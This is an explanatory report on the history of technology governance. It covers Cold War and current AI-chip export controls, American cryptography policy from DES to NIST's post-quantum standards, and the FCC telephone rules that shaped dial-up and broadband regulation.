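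CoCom members also used the procedure against one another. When the United States asked to export an IBM computer to a Chinese factory in 1978, Japan objected that it should have been the applicant, because the main parts came from outside the United States and IBM Japan had assembled them. The United States withdrew its application, Japan applied, and CoCom approved the same sale.

After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom members agreed to favour China over the Soviet Union. By 1981 computers made up 41% of the American export licences processed for China, up from 22% two years earlier. Gong concludes that CoCom, despite its restrictions, helped its members find terms on which they could trade with China. But those terms caused delays. The Chinese oil engineers waited about five years for their computer, which was no longer so advanced by the time they got it.

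### Did the controls hold back Soviet computing?

Soviet computers were years behind American ones throughout the period, but estimates of the gap vary. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control effort, wrote in 1978 that controls had contributed to a two-to-five-year American lead in electronics. The Pentagon later estimated that the lead in microelectronics had been 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s, and that Soviet acquisitions had cut it to 4 to 6 years by the mid-1980s. The later estimate drew on documents from a former engineer in Directorate T, so its account of the thefts is probably sound. But the two figures for the 1970s are far apart, and both come from the department that most wanted strict controls.

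Lind and Mastanduno think that the Soviet economic system held back Soviet technology more than CoCom did. Factory managers risked missing their production quotas if they stopped to install new equipment. Firms had few direct links with firms in other industries, so inventions seldom spread from one industry to another. The planners' strategy of copying Western technology made matters worse, because the West had newer technology by the time a copy worked. In the late 1960s, for example, the Soviet Union and its allies chose to build their own versions of IBM's System/360. The first came into production around 1972, eight years after IBM announced the original.

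The chemical industry is a rough comparison, since the Soviets could buy much of their chemical equipment openly. The economist Philip Hanson found that they still depended on foreign suppliers. At one plant, Soviet managers made British exporters expand the instruction "open valve A" to say that the operator should use both hands and turn the valve three times anticlockwise. If Soviet industry struggled to absorb technology it had bought legally, freer trade in computers would probably not have produced a Soviet computer maker comparable to IBM.

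This argument doesn't fit easily with the Pentagon's figures, though. If the Soviets absorbed technology so badly, it is surprising that stealing it halved the American lead. One possible explanation is that the military, which had first call on money and engineers, absorbed technology much better than civilian industry did. A weapons laboratory could also benefit from owning a fast computer without being able to copy it. The controls may therefore have hampered Soviet weapons designers more than the Soviet computer industry. Hanson himself concluded that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities, and the evidence doesn't support a much firmer conclusion.

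### What outlived CoCom

In 1996 CoCom's former members and other states, including Russia, set up the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 participants. It took over much of CoCom's list of civilian goods with military uses, but it is not aimed at a named adversary. Members exchange information but make their own export decisions, and none can block another's sale. China does not belong, and Russia has obstructed updates to the lists.

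In the United States, the Export Administration Act of 1979 expired in 2001, but presidents used emergency powers to keep its regulations in effect until Congress passed a permanent replacement in 2018. A 1959 rule that extends American controls to foreign goods made with American technology is also still in use. The US government relied on it to stop chipmakers in Taiwan and elsewhere from supplying China.

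Officials also kept using performance thresholds, levels of computing power above which a rule applies, but they have had to replace the unit of measurement three times.

| Unit | In use | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Processing data rate | Until 1991 | Bits handled per second |
| Composite theoretical performance | 1991–2006 | Millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), adjusted for the length of the numbers |
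| Adjusted peak performance | Since 2006, for whole computers | Calculations on long (64-bit) numbers, weighted by type of processor |
| Total processing performance | Since 2023, for AI chips | Operations per second times the length of the numbers |

The changes mattered because AI chips get most of their speed from calculations on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, which the 2006 unit does not count. An official who used only that unit would badly underestimate the chips' performance.

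### Why thresholds wear out

Suppose a government sets its limit at ten times the speed of an ordinary computer, and the speed of ordinary computers doubles every 18 months. The limit lasts until they are ten times faster:

18 months × log₂ 10 = 18 × 3.32 ≈ 60 months

An export rule written for supercomputers covers office machines after five years. Even a more cautious limit, set at a hundred times the speed of an ordinary computer, lasts only ten years.

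The revisions of the 1990s roughly match this arithmetic. In October 1995 the Clinton administration announced new limits for a group of countries that included Russia, China and India. Exporters could sell computers below these limits without an individual licence.

| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
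| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

Over the whole period, the civilian limit doubled about every 16 months and the military limit about every 11. But officials raised them unevenly, making no changes for almost four years and then five increases in thirty months. Politics explains much of the delay. After American computers reached Russian nuclear weapons laboratories without licences, Congress in 1997 required exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to these countries and made the president wait six months before raising that figure. In 1999 Apple could advertise a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as something the US government considered a weapon.

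The 1995 limits drew on *Building on the Basics* (Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart, 1995), which gave three conditions for such controls to work. Some important military task must require fast computers, a hostile country must have the expertise to attempt it, and governments must be able to keep track of the kind of computer involved. Small, cheap machines that dealers sell by the thousand fail the last condition, especially if the owner can upgrade them without the manufacturer's help.

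A sensible limit is therefore above the speed of the fastest machine that anyone can get regardless of the rules, and below the speed that the military tasks require. Once the first speed exceeds the second, no limit is worth having. The study put the fastest uncontrollable machines at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in 1995 and expected 7,000 to 8,000 by 1997. Many of the military applications needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS, so the gap was about to close. GAO complained in 1998 that the study had offered no empirical evidence that the machines were uncontrollable. The complaint is fair, because a computer's being on sale in many shops does not show that a weapons laboratory can buy hundreds of them unnoticed.

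### The chip rules of October 2022 and 2023

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and of the equipment for making them. The limit on chips had two parts, processing power and the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The first part grew into the current unit, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-and-add steps the chip can do each second, and the formula counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number the chip works on. If a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. Nvidia's A100 chip does 156 trillion steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800.

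Nvidia responded with the A800, which matched the A100's processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600. Since the rule applied only to chips above both limits, Nvidia could sell the A800 in China. A year later the administration dropped the data speed test and added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. Exporters then needed a licence for data centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it met neither pair of conditions.

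The revised rule also covered the RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card that had gone on sale in the same month as the original rule. In the 1990s officials would have taken this as a reason to raise the limit, but this time the government wanted China to fall further behind as the best chips improved. A fixed limit has that effect, but it also restricts more and more ordinary products.

The equipment rules are closer to what Bucy had in mind, and by the 1995 study's criteria they should be easier to enforce than the rules on chips. Dealers can move thousands of AI chips in small boxes. The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, are enormous and need regular service from engineers at ASML, the Dutch company that is their only maker. Chinese chipmakers have never been allowed to buy one, but they stockpiled the previous generation of machines before the allies' restrictions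 began and have used them to make advanced chips at a lower yield.

### Do control lists always grow and leak?

The Biden administration called its policy a high fence around a small yard, meaning strict controls on a narrow set of technologies. Lind and Mastanduno predict from CoCom's history that the list of controlled items will grow and enforcement will weaken. They argue that civilian and military technology overlap too much for a narrow list to seem adequate. Presidents also add items to punish bad behaviour, as Carter and Reagan did over Afghanistan and Poland, and politicians gain nothing by defending a sale that may later embarrass them. A longer list weakens enforcement because there are more licences to process and allies lose more business.

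Lind and Mastanduno find the same pattern since 2022. The October 2023 rule extended licence requirements to 43 more countries, and a December 2024 rule added memory chips and 24 types of manufacturing equipment. Meanwhile, journalists traced smuggled Nvidia chips worth $1 billion, and Chinese companies legally rented restricted chips from cloud services. Lind and Mastanduno also think that China, unlike the Soviet Union, can use the technology it gets, and that scarcity may speed up Chinese innovation. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model rivalled American ones in January 2025 with far fewer chips.

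Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, drew the opposite lesson that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that DeepSeek's success mostly exposed gaps that the government had since closed, because the company had trained on chips that were legal when it bought them, along with some that were probably smuggled. Falling training costs were also normal in the industry, and companies spent the savings on larger models. He thought the controls could keep out of China the millions of chips that the most powerful systems would need, even if they could not keep out tens of thousands. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains from the controls, but DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has the opposite interest and had named the chip embargo as his company's main problem.

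On this view, a longer list is often just maintenance. The A800 was a predictable response to a badly drawn limit, and a government that left the limit alone would have had no control. Defenders can also point out that controls can succeed despite some smuggling. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024. Smuggling would hardly matter at the low end of that range but would matter a great deal at the high end, so the dispute depends partly on how many chips were smuggled, which nobody knows.

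CoCom loosened its restrictions as well as tightening them, and its lists seem to have followed the American view of the threat. Members cut the restrictions on China throughout the 1970s, when Washington wanted a partner against Moscow. There is stronger evidence that technology leaked through the controls and that they strained relations with allies. In 1982, European governments told their firms to ignore American sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline.

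The claim that scarcity helps China is the weakest part of the case. China set up its national chip fund in 2014, long before the 2022 rules, and would have kept building a chip industry without them. The controls gave Chinese firms a stronger reason to buy from that industry, but also took away the best tools. Reuters judged in October 2026 that the chip controls had so far helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, although Chinese companies were narrowing the gap (*Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, AsiaOne, 2026). As with the Soviet Union, other causes may explain part of the lead, including the American companies' larger budgets.

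### American and Chinese rules in late 2026

The United States still bars sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but it has bargained over the tier below them. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted the H20, and by August it had allowed sales again, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on minerals. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers. Licensed chips were still not shipping by September 2026, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

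A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. It equals only about 330 of the newer B200s, and will equal even fewer of the chips that follow. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

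The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes the earlier case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reported that China has held off retaliating while it watches how Washington enforces the rule.

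The November rule also removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The scheme would have controlled the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials had announced in May 2025 that they would not enforce it, so it stayed in the regulations for eighteen months with little or no effect.

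The same figure appears in China's first proposal for broad controls on AI exports. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and its science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control catalogue. The draft covers sales, licences and foreign takeovers of companies that own the technology. Rong Zhihui's *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026), an article in a Chinese magazine, connects the draft with Manus, a company that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. In April, Chinese regulators ordered the parties to undo the sale. The draft controls know-how in Bucy's sense and leaves ordinary foreign customers free to use Chinese models through apps and websites.

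According to Rong, the draft restricts a model's core technology if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or ranks among the world's ten most capable. Three Chinese models already exceed the parameter limit. Two of them have open versions, which the draft exempts because anyone can download them, so for now it would mainly affect closed models such as Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. The computing and parameter limits will become outdated, as CoCom's did. The top-ten test will stay current, but someone has to decide which models are in the top ten. Public comments closed on 15 November, and exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies until a final catalogue takes effect.

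## Did government limits on cryptography last?

Most American limits on cryptography from the 1970s and 1980s no longer restrict anyone. The cipher that the government approved in 1977 is obsolete, its plan to review research papers before publication had little effect, and the government had dropped most export limits by 2000. The main practice that survives is that a civilian agency chooses encryption standards and industry adopts them, often outside the United States.

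Encryption turns a message into text that nobody can read without a key. On a computer, the key is a string of bits (ones and zeros). If the cipher is good, an eavesdropper can do no better than try the possible keys one by one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values and a 56-bit key about 72 quadrillion. If the key is long enough, the designers can safely publish everything else about the cipher.

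### The Data Encryption Standard

By the early 1970s, federal agencies wanted a common way to protect unclassified data. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had the expertise but did not want to reveal how it designed ciphers. The job went to the National Bureau of Standards, which already set federal computer standards under the Brooks Act. The Bureau published a call for designs in May 1973. It had no cryptographer on staff, so NSA judged the entries, according to *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* (Kostyuk and Landau, 2022). The first call drew no suitable designs, but IBM submitted a cipher in response to a second call in August 1974. IBM had begun working on ciphers for banks, including Lloyds in London, which wanted to secure its cash dispensers.

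NSA's staff disagreed about whether to help. A good public cipher might spread to foreign governments and drug traffickers whose messages the agency wanted to read. But NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American government and defence industry telephone calls on a large scale. According to an internal NSA history, the compromise its staff had in mind was a cipher that only a massive search for the key could break. NSA helped IBM strengthen the design against subtler attacks. It also pressed IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56.

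In 1978 a Senate committee publicly reported that NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had agreed the key was long enough, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *The Data Encryption Standard* (1987). IBM had agreed only after bargaining that NSA kept secret for decades.

The Bureau published the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in January 1977. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford, who had recently shown how strangers could communicate secretly without sharing a key first, objected that its 56-bit key was too short. Critics thought a machine costing around $9 million could find a key. The Bureau replied that DES was adequate for its expected life and that it would review the standard every five years. The critics answered that some data stay sensitive for longer than that, and that a widely used cipher would be very hard to replace. They also suspected a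 hidden weakness in the cipher's substitution tables, which IBM had altered on NSA's advice without disclosing all its reasons.

They were wrong about the tables, since the changes seem to have protected DES against an attack that few people outside NSA and IBM then knew about. But they were right about the key, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed in 1998 by building a machine that could find a DES key in an average of four and a half days. The machine cost about $130,000 according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, or $250,000 according to Kostyuk and Landau. At the same speed, a search would have taken about 25 minutes for the 48-bit key that NSA wanted and more than three years for IBM's 64-bit key.

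The critics were also right about replacing DES. The Bureau, renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 1988, had expected DES to last 15 years, but after 23 years American banks still relied on it for almost all their encrypted transactions. Many users extended its life by applying it three times with different keys. NIST withdrew the original version in 2005 and barred federal agencies from encrypting new data with the triple version after 2023.

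### An open contest and a hidden back door

NIST chose the successor to DES in public. In 1997 it asked for comments on its selection criteria before inviting designs, then held conferences at which researchers attacked one another's entries. Only one of the 15 complete entries had exclusively American authors. Two Belgians designed the winner, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) in 2001. NSA approved it for classified data in 2003.

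AES now protects web traffic, wireless networks and stored files around the world. NIST has estimated its benefit to the American economy at $250 billion, but that figure depends on what firms would have used without it. A common standard was valuable because the private alternatives to DES in the 1990s did not work with one another, though a body other than NIST could have chosen one. Like the agency that reported the Brooks Act's savings, NIST was also assessing its own work, which gave it a reason to estimate generously.

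A scandal later tested NIST's standing. In 2006 it approved four methods of generating the random numbers from which software makes keys. NSA had pressed for one of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, which was unusually slow. Researchers soon warned that whoever chose its built-in constants might be able to predict its output. During the approval process NIST had looked for evidence that someone had corrupted the method, but had not considered whether someone could have. In 2013 documents leaked by Edward Snowden indicated that NSA had planted such a back door. NIST advised against the method within days and removed it the following year. By then Juniper, an American maker of network equipment, had used it in its products, and hackers linked to the Chinese government had reportedly changed the constants in 2012 to create their own back door.

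Cryptographers nevertheless kept working with NIST. When it asked for ciphers that could withstand quantum computers, it received 82 submissions from 25 countries, and it published the first standards from them in 2024. Kostyuk and Landau think this was partly because NIST made amends by reviewing its mistakes, hiring more specialists and setting stricter rules for dealing with NSA. They also think no other body has the money, the experience and the power to make a cipher compulsory for federal agencies. Landau once sat on a board that advised NIST, but the number of foreign entries supports her view.

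### Attempts to restrain research

NSA was less successful at controlling what researchers published. In July 1977 one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineers' institute that papers at an upcoming conference might break the arms export rules. He gave only his home address, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. The conference went ahead. Faculty members presented some of their students' papers so that their universities would defend them in court if necessary (Wallerstein, 1982, *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*).

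In April 1978 the government used a stronger tool, the secrecy order. The Patent Office placed one on an encryption device by George Davida, a professor in Wisconsin, and another on a cheap voice scrambler that three engineers in Seattle planned to sell. Anyone who disclosed the inventions risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Both orders caused an outcry, and the government lifted one in June and the other in October.

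The legal basis for going further was weak. Justice Department lawyers concluded in May 1978 that the arms export rules were unconstitutional if officials used them to block private research papers before publication (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*). The NSA drafted a bill to create a board that could hold back sensitive work for up to five years, but Congress was unwilling to pass it.

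Bobby Inman, NSA's director from 1977, therefore appealed to researchers directly. He met hostile professors at Berkeley, and in a public speech in 1979 he said he worried that published research might expose weaknesses in American codes or alert foreign governments to flaws in codes that NSA was reading. At his request, the American Council on Education convened a study group, which in 1981 recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors who took part would send their papers to NSA and a journal at the same time, and NSA could suggest changes or delays, which authors were free to reject. Davida, a member of the group, dissented because he feared that a voluntary system would become compulsory.

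By 1982 NSA had handled about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, resolving them with the authors. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so this was a sizable share. But MIT already sent NSA its cryptography papers, so the agency might have seen some of them anyway. Pierce reported in 1984 that the researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) said it was still in effect, although NSA had made only a few requests for changes and research had suffered no lasting harm.

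NSA's voluntary review scheme, whatever its formal status, could not survive the growth of the field because it relied on goodwill among a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew one another. Annual conferences began in California in 1981 and in Europe a year later, and foreign authors had little reason to consult an American spy agency. Reviewers could also miss the most important papers. NSA had seen the grant application behind RSA, the best-known cipher with separate public and private keys, and had returned it without comment because its wording was too general to reveal the threat. By the late 1990s the government depended on open research, since NIST needed published attacks on the candidates for AES, a new encryption standard, to choose among them.

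### Encryption as a munition

Export controls had more effect because they applied to products, and companies could not ignore them. The State Department listed most encryption as a munition, and NSA advised on licences. Other CoCom members had similar rules. By the mid-1990s American firms generally needed a munitions licence to export a product with a key longer than 40 bits. A machine as fast as the one that broke DES could have found a 40-bit key in about six seconds.

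NSA played down the burden, saying in written answers published in Abernathy's *The NSA Papers* (1992) that it approved over 90% of the applications the State Department referred to it. That figure leaves out firms that weakened a product before applying, or never applied because they expected a refusal.

The Clinton administration loosened the rules in steps. In late 1996 it moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods and allowed exports with 56-bit keys if the maker promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. It dropped that condition for 56-bit products in 1998. In January 2000 it allowed exports of retail products with keys of any length after a technical review. Officials had kept raising the limit on key length as technology overtook it, as they did with the speed limits on computers, but they eventually dropped the key limit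 for most consumer goods.

Software companies had lobbied for the change, and members of Congress had introduced several bills to force it. The controls had also become less useful to NSA, because more traffic ran through hard-to-tap fibre-optic cables and foreign governments had better ciphers. Kostyuk and Landau say that NSA dropped its support for strict controls in exchange for more money to break into networks. Encryption is still on the Commerce Department's list, and makers of some products must submit them for review or file reports. But ordinary phones and browsers cross borders with strong encryption.

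The old limits unintentionally weakened web security even after they ended. In the 1990s, software makers gave secure web connections a deliberately weak "export" mode alongside the full-strength one. They had no legal need for it after 2000, but many servers kept supporting it. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* that an attacker between a browser and a website could force the connection into this mode and then read it.

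The weak mode relied on a 512-bit number, which is short for this type of cryptography, though much longer than a DES key. Breaking it took a week of computing for each number, then about a minute for each connection. Because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same number, one week of computing could endanger connections to 7% of the million most popular secure websites. That figure measures exposure, not actual break-ins, and the main browsers soon began to reject such short numbers. Bhargavan later warned in a talk that obsolete cryptography can cause harm decades later.

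### Who should secure civilian computers?

NSA also sought authority over the computers of civilian agencies. In September 1984 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145), which covered classified systems and "sensitive, but unclassified" information. It made NSA's director responsible for reviewing and approving security standards for government systems. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) called the directive a positive step towards a common policy, but some members of Congress thought the president was intruding on Congress's authority.

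Two later moves by the administration added to the opposition. In 1986 John Poindexter, the national security adviser, issued the *Policy for Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. EPIC's *Computer Security Act of 1987* says the policy extended NSA's authority to computers outside government, although its full title mentions only federal systems. NSA also announced that it would stop endorsing DES products after 1988 and promote secret designs incompatible with them. Banks that had bought DES equipment faced the cost of replacing it.

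Congress responded with the Computer Security Act of 1987, which became law in January 1988. It put the Bureau of Standards, soon to be NIST, in charge of standards for protecting sensitive information in federal computers, and limited NSA to technical advice. *Law Sets Up Nonmilitary Data Rules* (Agres, 1988) reported that the information industry was delighted.

For its first decade, though, the Act changed less than its text suggests. NIST still had little money and few cryptographers. In 1989 it signed a memorandum with NSA that set up a joint working group, with three members from each agency, to review security techniques before NIST made them public. If the agencies could not agree within 60 days, either could take the dispute to the secretaries of defense and commerce, and it might then go to the president. NSA insisted that this gave it no veto. But NIST could not act until somebody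 settled the dispute, so an agency that opposed a standard could delay it by disagreeing.

NSA got its way on at least two important standards. In 1994 NIST approved a digital signature method that NSA preferred to the one industry already used. The same year it approved the cipher in the Clipper chip, a device that would encrypt telephone calls while the government held the keys in reserve. Only two of the 320 public comments on Clipper were favourable. This hostility helped persuade NIST's managers that companies would not accept another standard unless outside experts took part, so they ran the AES contest openly. Although the Act gave NIST the authority to lead, NIST needed the researchers' help to use that authority.

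In 2002 Congress replaced the main provisions of the 1987 Act with the Federal Information Security Management Act, which kept NIST in charge of these standards and still required it to consult NSA. The 1987 Act therefore survives through its successor. Its division of labour has also lasted in practice, although the Dual_EC_DRBG affair shows that NSA can have a great deal of influence as an adviser.

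The link to NIST's work on AI is less direct. A separate law, the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, which it published in January 2023 for voluntary use. Later that year the Commerce Department chose NIST to house a new institute for testing advanced AI models, which the department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, advises caution about using encryption policy as a model for AI, but the government still gave this work to an agency that encryption policy had helped to build. NIST's record in computer security made it an obvious choice, but it had also been the government's measurement laboratory since 1901, so it might well have got the AI work without the 1987 Act.

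## How did telephone rules from the 1970s shape the internet?

American telephone rules let people plug modems into ordinary lines, and let computer services use those lines without becoming regulated telephone companies. These rules made dial-up internet access cheap and opened the business to thousands of small firms, though the most famous ones probably get too much credit. The distinction the FCC drew in 1980 between carrying signals and processing information is still law under other names. In January 2025 a court relied on it to stop the FCC from regulating broadband companies the way it regulates telephone companies.

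### The problem in 1966

The FCC regulated telephone companies as common carriers, firms that must serve everyone on reasonable terms, but nobody regulated computing. A stockbroker's terminal was useless without a line to the computer that held the prices, and AT&T owned most of the lines. A telephone company could overcharge computer firms or refuse them service. It could also start selling computing itself and cover its losses with revenue from telephone customers who had no other provider.

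Most complaints at the time were about poor and expensive service. Blevins (2016), in *The FCC and the "Pre-Internet"*, used the FCC's archives to show what computer firms wanted. Leased lines ran at either 2,000 or 50,000 bits per second, so a customer who needed slightly more than the slow line had to pay for the fast one. AT&T also forbade customers to resell spare capacity or to share a leased line, even if one used it by day and the other by night.

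### The right to plug in

In the Carterfone case of June 1968, the FCC struck down AT&T's ban on attaching other suppliers' equipment to its telephone network and ruled that customers could attach any device that did not harm the network. It was troubled that the ban blocked Thomas Carter's device when customers could have used an AT&T device that did exactly the same thing.

AT&T's new tariff still allowed customers to connect outside equipment only through a protective unit rented from AT&T, and some state regulators kept enforcing the old bans. In 1975 the FCC adopted Part 68 of its rules, which let manufacturers register devices that met published technical limits. Anyone could then plug in a registered device without asking the telephone company. In 1976 and 1977, federal courts upheld the FCC's power to override the states.

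Modems benefited most from the rules. AT&T's modems had cost more than independent ones and had limited how fast customers could send data. By 1979, hundreds of companies were making modems, terminals and similar devices, according to the equipment makers' trade association.

### Three attempts to draw a line

When the First Computer Inquiry ended in 1971, the FCC left data processing unregulated, kept regulating communication, and said it would classify mixed services by their main purpose. Larger telephone companies could sell data processing only through a separate company with its own equipment and officers. Then the microprocessor put computing power into the customer's terminal, which made it harder to distinguish communication from data processing.

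In the Second Computer Inquiry, the FCC tried three new categories, and commenters found fault with every part of the scheme. Its final decision of 1980 used only two. A *basic service* offers pure capacity for moving information. An *enhanced service* is anything offered over the network that goes beyond this, because its computers do at least one of these things:

- act on the format, content, code or protocol of the customer's information
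- give the customer additional, different or restructured information
- let the customer interact with stored information.

The FCC regulated basic services but not enhanced ones. Telephone companies could sell enhanced services, but those that owned lines had to offer the underlying basic service to competitors on equal terms. After the FCC reconsidered its rules, only AT&T had to sell enhanced services through a separate subsidiary. In the Third Computer Inquiry in 1986, the FCC tried to replace the subsidiary requirement with accounting rules and other safeguards. Courts struck down much of that plan, but the two categories remained.

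### How the rules treated a dial-up service

Suppose a firm in Cleveland opens an online news archive in 1985. A subscriber's modem dials a local number, and the firm's computer finds an article and sends it back. The telephone call is a basic service, so the telephone company must provide it at a regulated price. The archive is an enhanced service because the subscriber interacts with stored information, so the firm doesn't have to file its prices with the FCC and can change what it sells at any time.

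The classification also kept the firm's costs down. Long-distance companies paid local telephone companies for every minute of a call that began or ended on a local network. In 1983 the FCC exempted enhanced services from these charges and treated their providers as ordinary business customers, who paid a flat monthly price for each line. Most American households also paid a flat rate for local calls, so a longer call usually added no telephone charge for the archive or its subscribers.

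A charge of one cent a minute would come to $18 a month for a subscriber who is online for 30 hours, nearly as much as the $20 that unlimited internet access typically cost in 1999. In June 1987, the FCC proposed ending the exemption, but it was still in place when Oxman described it twelve years later. By then, more than 6,000 companies were selling dial-up access, some of them to only a few hundred customers.

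### From the 1980 rule to the 2025 ruling

Congress wrote the distinction into the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and renamed both categories. A *telecommunications service* sends information of the user's choosing between points the user specifies, without changing its form or content. An *information service* offers the ability to acquire, store, retrieve or otherwise handle information via telecommunications. Of the two, only the seller of a telecommunications service is a common carrier.

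Dial-up access fit these definitions well, because one company usually sold the telephone call and another sold the connection to the internet. A broadband company sells both as a single product. If that product is a telecommunications service, the FCC can impose net neutrality rules, which forbid providers from blocking or slowing websites. The FCC has repeatedly changed its position on whether broadband is a telecommunications service.

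| Year | Decision | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | FCC, on dial-up internet access | Information service |
| 1998 | FCC, on fast telephone lines sold without internet access | Telecommunications service |
| 2002 | FCC, on internet access by cable | Information service |
| 2015 | FCC under Obama, on broadband | Telecommunications service |
| 2018 | FCC under Trump, on broadband | Information service |
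| 2024 | FCC under Biden, on broadband | Telecommunications service |
| 2025 | Sixth Circuit, on broadband | Information service |

Until 2024, courts had to accept an agency's reading of an ambiguous law it administered, as long as that reading was reasonable. The Supreme Court upheld the 2002 decision on that basis, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the 2015 and 2018 decisions, although those two contradicted each other. In June 2024, the Supreme Court told judges to find the best reading themselves.

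On 2 January 2025, the Sixth Circuit therefore set aside the 2024 order in *In re MCP No. 185*, without deferring to the FCC. The FCC had argued that broadband only carries information, which companies such as Netflix and Google provide. The judges answered that an information service need only offer the "capability" of retrieving information, and that broadband plainly does. The FCC objected that telephone service would then qualify too, since callers get information from each other. The judges replied that "information" in the statute means data stored on a computer, while a telephone company merely transmits what callers say.

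The judges also pointed out that the 1980 definition of enhanced services already covered interaction with stored information, and that Congress had declared in 1996 that it wanted the internet free of federal and state regulation. But the history is less favourable to the broadband companies than the ruling suggests. Blevins found nobody in the first inquiry, including the telephone companies, who had proposed deregulating the lines themselves. The FCC exempted enhanced services from regulation on the assumption that their providers would buy regulated transmission from another company. Under the Sixth Circuit's reading, a company that owns the line can avoid common carrier duties by selling internet access together with it.

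In August 2025, four groups that had defended the 2024 order announced they would not appeal (Free Press, *Public-Interest Groups Decline to Seek Supreme Court Review*, 2025). One of their lawyers said the ruling conflicted with two other appeals courts' rulings and that he expected to bring the issue to the Supreme Court in a later case (Broadband Breakfast, *Public Interest Groups Won’t Take Net Neutrality Case to Supreme Court Now*, 2025). The states' own net neutrality laws stayed in effect (Broadband Breakfast, *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*), so part of the dispute is now over what states may do. In September 2026, a cable industry group argued that the FCC could stop states from regulating broadband prices (Law360, *Cable Biz Insists FCC Can Preempt Broadband Rate Regs*).

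### Did the rules make the internet possible?

Many lawyers think the internet needed these rules. Cannon (2003), in *The Legacy of the Federal Communications Commission's Computer Inquiries*, called the inquiries necessary for the internet's success. Oxman thought the internet probably could not have developed without Part 68, though he was writing as an FCC official about the FCC's achievements.

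Blevins accepts that the FCC mattered, but thinks the Computer Inquiries were the wrong place to look. He gives more credit to Carterfone and to several obscure decisions about who could build, share and resell lines:

- In 1959 the FCC let large companies build private microwave links, and AT&T quickly cut its prices for big customers who might do so.
- In 1969 it let MCI, a new company, sell private lines between St. Louis and Chicago, six years after MCI had applied.
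- In 1971 it opened the private-line market to other new carriers, which had asked to build nearly 2,000 microwave stations.
- In 1976 it ended the bans on sharing and reselling leased lines, so a firm could rent capacity from AT&T, add computing and sell the two together.

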